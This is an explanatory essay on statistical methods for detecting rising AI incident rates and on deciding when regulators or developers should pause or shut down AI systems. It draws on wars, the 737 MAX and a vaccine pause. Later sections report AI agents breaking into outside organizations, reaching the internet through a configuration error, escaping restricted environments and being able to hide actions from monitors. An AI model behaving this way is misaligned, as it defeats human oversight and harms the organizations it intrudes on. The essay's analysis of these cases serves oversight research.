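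A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, avoids this. Each year the analyst adds the number of reports to a running total and subtracts 3, which is halfway between the old rate and the rate she wants to detect. If the total falls below zero, she resets it to zero, so quiet years can't build up a negative total that would offset later reports. She raises an alarm when the total reaches 4.

The analyst can also chart the time between events. A single gap varies too much to be useful, but the analyst can time each successive group of five reports. At two reports a year, a group takes two and a half years on average, and the analyst can raise an alarm if one takes less than about 11 months.

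Assuming that the rate changes just as a new count begins, the three alarms compare as follows:

| Alarm | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to detect a doubling | Average time to detect a tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six reports in a calendar year | 60 years | 4.7 years | 1.8 years |
| CUSUM reaches 4 | 85 years | 4.2 years | 1.9 years |
| Five reports within about 11 months | 60 years | 3.9 years | 1.3 years |

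The improvements are modest. The CUSUM is slightly slower to detect a tripling of the rate, and the timing chart needs reliable incident dates, which are often harder to establish than disclosure dates. All these methods also need a known baseline rate.

The Laplace trend test does not. If the rate is constant, reports are equally likely to fall anywhere in the period, so their average date should be close to the middle. For n reports in a period of length T, the test statistic is

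(average date − T/2) / (T / √(12n))

which roughly follows a standard normal distribution when there is no trend. The test works best for a steady rise. It can miss a rate that rises and then falls, and it does not show when a change happened.

### One invented series under five tests

Suppose that a regulator's first eight years bring 25 reports:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
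| Reports | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

No year reaches six reports, so the annual alarm never goes off. The CUSUM passes 4 in the eighth year. There are 8 reports in the first four years and 17 in the last four. If the rate had not changed, the chance of a rise at least that large would be 5.4%, which narrowly misses the 5% level. For the Laplace test, placing each report in the middle of its year gives an average date of 4.9 years, compared with the 4 expected at a constant rate. The statistic is 1.95, and the chance of one at least that high at a constant rate is 2.6%.

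A Bayesian change-point model gives the probability that the rate changed and a probability distribution for when it changed. Suppose an analyst starts with a 50% chance of no change and spreads the other 50% evenly over the seven boundaries between years. Her prior for each rate, before and after a change, is Gamma(1, 0.5), which has a mean of two reports a year. After eight years, the probability of a change has risen only to 53%. If the rate did change, the most probable time is after the second year, at 21%, and the ends of the fourth and fifth years are almost as probable.

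If she instead knows that the rate started at two and that any change would be a doubling, the same reports raise the probability of a change from 50% to 96%. Most of that difference comes from knowing the baseline. Eight years at two reports a year should produce about 16 reports, so 25 would be surprising. An analyst who doesn't know the baseline can explain the same total by a steady rate of about three a year. For a new reporting system, a few years of consistent counting may help more than a better test.

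The regulator also has to choose the test before seeing the data. Someone who ran all five on this series could cite the Laplace result as evidence of a rising trend or the annual alarm as reassurance. Acting on whichever of several tests goes off first also raises the false-alarm rate above that of any single test.

### Setting the alarm when misses cost more

Testing at the 5% level treats a false alarm as more serious than a missed increase. For AI incidents the reverse is often true, since a false alarm may lead to a few weeks of investigation, while a missed increase can leave a dangerous system running for years.

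Suppose that before each year's count there is a 10% chance that the rate has doubled from two to four. Observing k reports multiplies the odds of a doubling by 2^k × e^(−2):

| Reports in the year | Probability that the rate has doubled |
|---|---|
| 3 | 11% |
| 4 | 19% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 6 | 49% |
| 7 | 66% |

If missing a doubling of the rate is as bad as a false alarm, the regulator should investigate only when a doubling is more likely than not, which takes seven reports in a year. If a miss is five times as bad, the threshold falls to a probability of one in six, which takes four reports. If it is ten times as bad, three reports are enough, but the regulator will then have a false alarm in about a third of the years when the rate hasn't changed.

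A sensitive alarm is reasonable only if the response to it is proportionate. An alarm that goes off at three reports could justify asking developers for their logs, but it would be a poor reason to suspend a product.

### More reports without a higher rate

All these tests look for a change in the rate of reports. That rate is itself the product of four things:

reports per year = incidents per unit of exposure × exposure × share covered by the definition × share found and reported

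If exposure grows by 30%, and a wider definition of an incident and better detection each add 10%, reports increase by 57% even though AI systems are no more dangerous per hour of use.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, recorded an increase of about this size. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), a chapter of the annual AI Index from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reports that the database had 233 incidents for 2024, 56.4% more than for 2023. The next edition, *Responsible AI* (2026), gives 362 for 2025, a further rise of 55%.

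Chance is very unlikely to explain this increase. If the 595 incidents in the two years were independent and equally likely to fall in either year, the probability of 362 or more in the second would be less than one in 10 million. But that calculation assumes equal exposure, and people used AI systems much more in 2025 than in 2024.

Engineers at Microsoft had the same problem with their cloud service, Azure, where interruptions increased as the number of machines grew. They switched to an "Annual Interruption Rate", the number of interruptions that a customer running 100 virtual machines for a year could expect (Pandey, Dang and colleagues, 2020, *Breaking hypothesis testing for failure rates*). To compare two such rates, they use the coin-toss test with a weighted coin. If the rate has not changed, each event falls in the second period with probability T₂/(T₁ + T₂), where T₁ and T₂ are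 the exposures in the two periods.

Applied to the AI Incident Database, this test can give opposite answers:

| Assumed growth in AI use, 2024 to 2025 | Incidents expected in 2025 if the rate was constant | Change in incidents per unit of use |
|---|---|---|
| None | 298 | up 55% |
| 55% | 362 | none |
| 100% | 397 | down 22% |

In the last row, the fall would be statistically significant, with about a 0.15% chance of arising by luck. There is no agreed measure of exposure for the thousands of products the database covers, so we can't tell from the counts which row is closest to the truth.

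The way a database collects incidents can also distort the trend. Stanford HAI warns that the AI Incident Database's coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. Growing press interest in AI could therefore raise the count even if incidents were no more frequent. The database also keeps adding cases from past years, so the latest year's count is usually incomplete and can make a rising trend look flat.

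The OECD runs a separate monitor that collects incidents automatically from news in many languages. Its monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database had for all of 2025, and its six-month average was 326 a month. The two sources show the same trend, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems because both depend on the news.

In a business survey by the AI Index and McKinsey, the share of organizations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that had incidents, however, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The same firms may have been using AI more heavily, but better detection could also explain the rise, and the survey can't distinguish the two.

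None of these counts provides much evidence about catastrophes. Stanford HAI's examples for 2025 include hateful posts by the chatbot Grok, romance scams with fake videos of a Chinese actor, and fraudulent copies of a bankrupt fabric retailer's website. The number of such cases could double without any change in the risk that an AI agent escapes control.

Reports can jump even more sharply when people look harder for incidents. After the Hugging Face breach of July 2026, companies, journalists and California's Attorney General disclosed or alleged earlier incidents from May and June. A chart by date of disclosure would place all of these after the breach, making it look as if the breach had set off more incidents.

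Suppose that four incidents happen every year and developers normally report one of them. After a scandal, they report three of the current year's four. They also search their logs for the previous two years and report four of the six incidents they had missed. Reports rise from one to seven, which is just enough for the two-period test to detect an increase, although the number of incidents per year never changed.

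An analyst can reduce such errors in several ways:

- Count incidents by the date they happened, and mark the years that a retrospective search covered.
- When a definition changes, apply the old and the new one side by side for at least a year.
- Check whether serious incidents rise as fast as minor ones. A harder search mostly adds minor cases, because the serious ones were already difficult to miss.
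- Review a fixed number of randomly chosen agent runs each quarter by the same method. The share with a loss of control then doesn't depend on total use or on what developers choose to report.

The random review seems the most useful of these because it holds exposure, definition and effort constant. It needs access to developers' logs, and it would have to be large. If one run in 10,000 involved a loss of control, a sample of 20,000 runs a year would contain only about two cases, which would still be too few for the regulator to reliably detect a rising rate.

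### What two centuries of wars can show

The record of wars is much longer than the record of AI incidents, yet historians and statisticians still disagree about whether major wars have become rarer. Few large wars between states have occurred since 1945, a period often called the "long peace". Clauset (2018), in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars*, asked whether the long peace reflects a lasting change or whether a stable but highly variable system would produce such a period anyway.

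His data cover 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He calls a war large if it is in the top quarter by battle deaths, which means at least 26,625. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, gives the counts:

| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

The observed rate of large wars fell by half, but the two-period test gives a 9.8% chance of five or fewer in the second period even if the underlying rate had not changed. One fewer war after 1940 would have roughly halved that chance.

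Clauset used simulation instead. He kept the starting dates of the 95 wars and repeatedly drew a new size for each from the historical sizes, so the chance that a war was large stayed constant over time. In 62% of the simulated histories, at least one 64-year period had five or fewer large wars.

The two results differ mainly because they answer different questions. The 9.8% applies if someone had named 1940 as the turning point in advance, and the 62% applies if they would have been equally impressed by a quiet stretch at any time. People noticed the long peace after it had happened, which favours Clauset's question. But the end of the Second World War was not an arbitrary date, because it brought nuclear weapons and the United Nations, so 62% probably understates the evidence for a change.

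Clauset also calculated how long the pattern would have to continue before a stable process could no longer plausibly explain it. At one large war every 12.8 years, it would take about 100 years from 2003. With no large wars at all, it would take only a few decades less. In the Nautilus interview *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he gave a range of 100 to 140 years and said that a model including who fought, where and why might need fewer. His analysis shows that any change was not dramatic, but it does not rule out a smaller one.

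The record is weaker still for the deadliest conflicts. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts over 2,000 years. Those that killed more than 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, so a constant rate gives a 52% chance of none in 60 years. By the rule of three, it would take about 280 years without one to reject that rate at 95% confidence. If deaths are scaled to today's world population, more of the old wars pass the threshold and the average gap falls to 35 years. The chance of none in 60 years is then 18%, and it would take about 105 years without one to reject the constant rate.

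Cirillo and Taleb wrote that their data were "not in favor (nor against)" a structural change. Taleb's later book, *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020), makes the stronger claim that the risk of violent conflict has not been decreasing. The first statement is better, because a test with so little power would probably have missed a real decrease.

Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) did find changes in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, where they looked for any number of breaks without choosing dates in advance. Their algorithm divides the series into segments, measures how well each segment fits the data, and adds a penalty for every extra break. If the penalty is too low, the algorithm finds breaks in pure noise. It found changes around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others in the 1830s and 1994. They analysed the sizes of wars in order and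 ignored the time between them, while Clauset asked how fast large wars accumulate, so the two results do not directly contradict each other.

Their tests on simulated data give reason to be cautious about such methods. They generated 600 wars whose size distribution changed once, at the midpoint, and most of the methods they tried did not find exactly one change.

*Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) found no decline in the raw sizes of wars, but when it analysed proportions instead, it found some evidence of a decline from 1947. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) tried to date the change more precisely by adding data on how often books use certain words. This helps only if vocabulary and war changed at the same time, which the paper describes as a strong assumption.

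Researchers also disagree about which denominator to use. Dividing war deaths by world population gives a useful measure of each person's risk. Clauset objects that population has grown so fast that this almost always produces a decline, even if wars are as frequent and deadly as before. Dividing AI incidents by the number of queries could also produce a decline if most of the new queries are harmless.

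AI catastrophes would be about as hard to track as large wars. If the five invented developers had a rate of 0.02 catastrophes per developer-year, together they would average one every ten years. Detecting a doubling of that rate with 80% power would take 200 years of records before the change and 200 after.

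## Deciding what to do after one or two serious incidents

Statistical tests for a rising rate need more catastrophes than any regulator would allow. After one or two, officials have to update their prior beliefs and compare the consequences of acting with those of waiting.

### How far one event should move belief

Suppose that a regulator is 90% confident that the five invented developers together would cause one catastrophe every 100 years on average. She gives the other 10% to a pessimistic view, one every two years. If k catastrophes occur in t years, the odds in favour of the pessimistic view are multiplied by

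50^k × e^(−0.49t)

Here 50 is the ratio of the two yearly rates, 0.5 and 0.01, and 0.49 is their difference. One catastrophe in the first year multiplies the odds in favour of the pessimistic view by about 31, raising them from 1:9 to 3.4:1.

| Record | Probability of the pessimistic view | Chance of at least one catastrophe next year |
|---|---|---|
| Before any data | 10% | 5% |
| One catastrophe in year 1 | 77% | 31% |
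| One in year 1, none in year 2 | 68% | 27% |
| One in year 1, one in year 2 | 99% | 39% |

A year without a catastrophe changes the probability of the pessimistic view much less than a catastrophe does. After the first catastrophe, about seven clean years would be needed to bring that probability back down to 10%. A regulator who initially gave the pessimistic view a 1% probability would give it 24% after one catastrophe and 90% after two.

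The jump is this large because the two views' rates are so different. If the pessimistic rate were one catastrophe in 20 years instead of one in two, a catastrophe in the first year would raise the probability of the pessimistic view from 10% to 35%. The calculation assumes that the events are independent and that developers do not change their systems after the first one. Both assumptions are doubtful.

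### When waiting costs more than acting

A probability of 77% does not by itself justify any particular action. That depends on what the regulator could lose while she learns more. If an event costs L, the average rate is λ, learning more takes time t, and a safeguard removes a share r of the risk, she should act now when

r × λ × t × L > cost of the safeguard over that time

The average rate is the right one to use here because a second or third catastrophe would add to the loss.

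Suppose that a catastrophe costs $1 billion and an investigation takes three months. Suppose also that restricting the developers' most dangerous systems during those months costs $50 million and removes all the risk. Before any catastrophe, the average rate is 0.059 a year and the expected loss over three months is $15 million, so the restriction isn't worth its cost. After one catastrophe, the average rate rises to 0.39 a year and the expected loss to $97 million, which makes the restriction worthwhile. If the restriction removed only half the risk, it would prevent $49 million of expected loss, about what it costs.

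The restriction breaks even if the pessimistic view has a 39% probability of being true. This threshold depends heavily on the size of the loss. If a catastrophe cost $10 billion, the threshold would be 2%, and the regulator should have imposed the restriction before anything went wrong.

She can also investigate before deciding. Suppose the investigation is free and reveals the true rate. The table gives the expected cost of catastrophes and restrictions combined over the next year, in millions of dollars.

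| Policy | Before any catastrophe | After one | After two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 59 | 389 | 495 |
| Restrict for the whole year | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Investigate for three months, then decide | 37 | 215 | 272 |
| Restrict while investigating, then decide | 72 | 168 | 199 |

Before any catastrophe, the cheapest policy is to investigate without restricting anything. After one, it is to restrict and investigate at the same time.

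The value of information is how much an investigation would save compared with the best policy without one. It is $22 million before any catastrophe, $32 million after one and only $1 million after two, because by then the regulator is nearly sure of the answer. These are upper limits, since real investigations cost money and can reach the wrong conclusion.

Reversible measures need less evidence because the regulator can drop them if she learns they are unnecessary. Suppose an investigation costs $50 million and the alternative is an irrevocable ten-year ban that costs $2 billion. Restricting the systems during the investigation is worthwhile once the pessimistic view is more than 39% probable. The ban is cheaper than restricting and investigating only if that view is more than 97% probable.

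### The 737 MAX between its two crashes

The FAA faced this decision after a Boeing 737 MAX flown by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A faulty sensor had set off MCAS, new flight-control software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. On 7 November, the FAA ordered airlines to make pilots aware of the procedure for recovering from such a dive. According to FlightGlobal, the order did not mention MCAS.

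The FAA completed a formal risk analysis on 3 December, using a method called TARAM. A later draft of the FAA's *Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology (TARAM) Handbook* sets out the basic calculation:

expected deaths = frequency of the fault × exposure × chance that the fault causes an accident × deaths per accident

In an invented example, a part fails once in 10 million flight hours and the fleet will fly 60 million hours over its remaining life, so the expected number of failures is 6. If 1 failure in 100 causes an accident and each accident kills 120 people, the fleet can expect 0.06 accidents and 7.2 deaths. Analysts also estimate each person's risk per flight hour, the fleet's risk over the next 90 days, and how long a fix can take before the accumulated risk reaches a guideline.

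For the MAX, the FAA assumed that the fleet would grow to 4,800 aircraft and that 1% of crews would fail to carry out its order. The Columbian newspaper reported a resulting forecast of 15.4 crashes and 2,921 deaths over the fleet's life of 30 to 40 years. The FAA's guideline required at least an airworthiness directive, a binding safety order, for any forecast above 0.02 crashes. The forecast was 770 times that threshold, but the FAA had already issued a directive almost four weeks earlier, and the guideline did not require it to ground the aircraft.

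Airlines kept flying the MAX while Boeing worked on the software. On 10 March 2019, 14 weeks after the analysis, an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed and killed 157 people. The FAA completed another TARAM analysis on 12 March and grounded the aircraft the next day.

The December forecast became public at a congressional hearing nine months later. Peter DeFazio, who chaired the House transportation committee, said the FAA had "rolled the dice" with passengers' safety (Aerospace America, 2019). Steve Dickson, who had become FAA administrator that August, replied that the agency had taken "immediate aggressive action" by issuing its order within days of the first crash. He told CNBC that the analysis was meant to help decide how quickly Boeing had to fix MCAS. Boeing said its own TARAM analysis was consistent with the FAA's conclusions.

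The FAA's figures make the decision to keep flying easier to defend than the total of 15 crashes suggests. If 15.4 crashes were spread evenly over 35 years, the chance of at least one in 14 weeks would be about 11%. But fewer than 400 of the 4,800 aircraft were in service by March 2019, so the forecast implied a chance several times lower for the 14 weeks in question. Grounding the fleet to avoid such a small risk would have been very expensive.

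The problem was the assumption that only 1% of crews would fail. The night before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely, so the known record was one crash in two cases. The FAA's order gave some reason to expect a lower failure rate, but nobody had measured how much lower. Because the factors multiply, a failure rate of 10% would have raised the forecast to 154 crashes. If the FAA had been 90% sure of the 1% figure and had allowed a 10% chance that half of crews would fail, the average forecast would have been about 91 crashes, nearly six times the forecast using 1% alone.

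Congress later required the National Academies of Sciences to review the method. The FAA refused to discuss the December 2018 analysis with the expert panel, which made 13 recommendations. The panel asked for guidance on uncertain inputs, better data on how crews respond to emergencies, and independent peer review after significant in-flight incidents. It suggested the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's probabilistic risk analysis as a model. It also found that the FAA had only one recognized expert on TARAM. Robert Jones, a former FAA safety engineer, told The Columbian that he had asked several pilots how often crews would respond wrongly to a different aircraft problem. Their answers varied hugely, and he settled on 1 in 100.

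Better numbers might not have been enough to justify grounding the aircraft, but the FAA also had less expensive options. It could have told pilots about MCAS and required them to practise handling the failure in a simulator. Both would have been worthwhile at a much lower probability of another crash than a grounding would.

### Pausing a vaccine after six cases

US health agencies acted on much smaller numbers in April 2021. Six women who had received Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine developed a rare kind of blood clot in the brain together with a low platelet count, and one died. Doctors had given about 6.8 million doses by then. On 13 April, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Food and Drug Administration recommended pausing use of the vaccine.

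The rate was 0.9 cases per million doses, with a 95% interval from about 0.3 to 1.9. The agencies did not know whether these were most of the cases or the first of many, since doctors had not been looking for the combination. They also needed to warn doctors that heparin, a standard treatment for clots, could make this type worse.

By the end of the ten-day pause, investigators had confirmed 15 cases, three of them fatal, in about 8 million doses, which doubled the estimated rate. Most of the patients were women under 50. The agencies concluded that the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks and let vaccination resume with a warning. When more cases appeared later, they recommended other vaccines over Johnson & Johnson's.

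The harm from the pause is harder to estimate. About 700 Americans a day were dying of Covid-19, or about 2 in every million people. If the pause delayed vaccination by ten days for 2 million people at average risk, and the vaccine would have protected them fully, the delay would have caused about 40 deaths. At the rate found during the pause, 2 million doses would have caused fewer than one death from clots.

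On these assumptions, the pause saved lives only if nearly everyone could switch quickly to another vaccine, or if the information and warnings prevented many later deaths. The first condition was plausible because Pfizer's and Moderna's vaccines made up more than 95% of US doses, although Johnson & Johnson's single dose was especially useful for people who were hard to reach twice. Surveys showed that the pause reduced confidence in Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, but its effect on total vaccinations is unclear because demand was already close to its peak.

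The agencies' decision therefore looks reasonable mainly because the pause was short and there were substitutes. The FAA had neither advantage with the MAX, because a software fix would take months and airlines could not easily replace the aircraft. But the FAA could have given pilots better information without grounding the planes.

### Triggers, sequential tests, precaution and judgment

The best argument for fixing a trigger in advance is that people agree to it before they know whose product it will stop. After an accident, a company under pressure can always find reasons why its case is different. A trigger works only if it covers the right events and leads to a strong enough response. The FAA's guideline of 0.02 did not lead to a strong enough response.

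The AI Kill Switch Act, a federal bill, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a covered incident, with a penalty of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. But the bill might not cover a similar breach, because it applies only to systems offered to third parties and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face breach began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released.

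A sequential test lets officials decide without waiting for a fixed date. If the competing rates are one catastrophe in 100 years and one in two years, a single catastrophe within about two years and four months would raise the likelihood ratio to the earlier test's upper limit of 16. If the pessimistic rate were only one in 50 years, it would take five catastrophes. With only a few catastrophes, a sequential test is therefore useful only when the competing rates are very far apart, and officials have to choose those rates in advance. The test is better suited to milder incidents.

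The argument for precaution is strongest when the first event could be too large to recover from, or when stopping takes preparation. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board but spoke only for himself, makes this kind of argument in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security and governance to stop later. He argues that the Hugging Face breach followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, and that the main differences were that the agents didn't see humans as obstacles and didn't aim to take over completely.

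He puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. There are no past takeovers to check that figure against, but the expected-loss rule would justify acting at a lower probability. The regulator's break-even probability was only 2% for a $10 billion loss, and a takeover would be far worse.

Precaution can also have serious drawbacks. Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced AI development until a new federal department was fully staffed and had safety rules in place. During the pause, developers could not train or modify covered systems, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. Critics say slowing US development could make the country less competitive. A long pause could also delay useful medical or security tools, just as pausing a vaccine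 leaves some people unprotected. And the pause could last long after officials had learned what they needed to know, because it would not end until the department had finished hiring and making rules.

Case-by-case judgment can use details that no rule covers. The vaccine cases stood out because all six women developed the same unusual combination of symptoms within about two weeks of vaccination, and doctors learned much more from that pattern than from the number of cases. But commercial pressure can distort judgment more easily than the other approaches, and outsiders may be unable to check it, as the Academies' panel discovered.

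For AI, it seems best to use fixed triggers for temporary measures that cause little disruption, such as preserving logs, restricting internet access or pausing a training run. Officials can then use judgment to decide whether to lift a measure or make it stricter. This limits the harm from a false alarm and does not require anyone to foresee every kind of incident.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's pauses

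OpenAI's first pause combined a fixed trigger with a response to an incident. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) attributed the slowdown to the Hugging Face breach and to preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in the company's safety framework. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety.

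Anthropic, whose models had also broken into outside organizations, took similar steps. In a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, it said it had stopped external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in the company's own services, some of which let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while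 hiding from its monitors. It restarted training on 1 October.

These findings show the value of information, because OpenAI discovered the flaws without having to wait for another real escape. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, and attackers could have exploited it against other companies' systems. OpenAI would have learned almost nothing from 11 days without an incident, which would lower the odds of the pessimistic view by about 1.5% in the invented regulator's calculation. Any case for restarting so soon therefore had to depend on the repairs and tests.

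Outsiders could not fully check that case. On 22 October, METR and the safety organization Redwood Research disclosed weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system during a pilot review earlier in 2026. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that OpenAI told the two organizations it had since patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. A review that began after the July breach had also led OpenAI to notify more than 100 organizations of unauthorized activity by its agents.

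A developer that decides alone may also stop too rarely. Suppose a catastrophe costs $1 billion and the developer expects to pay only a quarter of it. After one catastrophe, the expected loss over three months is $97 million for society but $24 million for the developer. A restriction that costs the developer $50 million would therefore cost it more than it could save. Liability or a competitor's lead could move the decision in either direction. Both companies paused voluntarily in 2026, so they either expected to bear a large share of the cost or cared about more than their own losses.

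### California's proposed shutdown power

California's government wants the state to be able to stop a dangerous system when its developer does not. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend stronger AI safety laws, including a requirement for a "kill switch". CalMatters noted that SB 1047, a bill he vetoed two years earlier, contained a similar requirement. Newsom released the agencies' recommendations on 18 November.

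Under a California proposal, state officials could order a developer to halt a model on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect immediately, but the developer could challenge it in court and ask for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the imminent danger passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported that the power is meant for companies that refuse to contain their systems.

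The proposal also has measures that would help officials decide:

- Developers would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and the state would widen the range of incidents they must report.
- Licensed outside auditors would assess models during training, development and deployment, and give regulators their unredacted findings.
- Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they can shut a model down.

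The state might assign auditors so that companies do not choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs.

An order that officials can narrow or lift is easier to justify than a permanent ban, but "compelling evidence" could still be too high a standard. If the invented regulator took it to mean 90% confidence in the pessimistic view, she would be only 77% confident after one catastrophe and would have to wait for a second, even though acting was worthwhile at 39%. A high standard is useful because businesses and hospitals may depend on a model and officials will usually know less about it than its developer. It would be better to set a lower standard for limited orders, such as cutting a model's internet access, and a higher one for complete shutdowns, because shutdowns cause more disruption.

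Emergency orders may also come too late to stop a fast attack. The Hugging Face breach ended before OpenAI had linked it to its own test, so even a 48-hour reporting deadline, counted from discovery, would not have brought officials in soon enough. An order could prevent a repeat, but stopping a fast attack in progress depends on the developer's own monitoring and automatic controls.

California's advisers treated self-improving AI differently. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input. Instead of recommending an immediate cap, the advisers would have the state hold this power in reserve until automated AI research created a material risk of catastrophe. A campaign page, AI Special Session's *Newsom*, calls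 for a cap now because the danger may become clear only when it is too late to act. The campaign's argument is sound if warning signs are likely to arrive late. The advisers' approach depends on the state spotting those signs early, which would require another of their proposals, that developers disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI research.

None of this was law by early December. Saxena (2026) reported in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* that Newsom asked lawmakers on 23 November to pass the proposals before he left office. On 1 December, Newsom said he would issue an executive order the following week to let agencies start preparing for the new laws. Four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the recommendations, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026). A special session would let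 the laws take effect immediately, but Chris Micheli, a legislative expert, thought one unlikely before the end of the year. In KALW's *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability* (2026), he explained that the new Legislature would meet briefly on 7 December and then break until 4 January, the day Governor-elect Xavier Becerra takes office. Becerra has promised to move quickly on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority".
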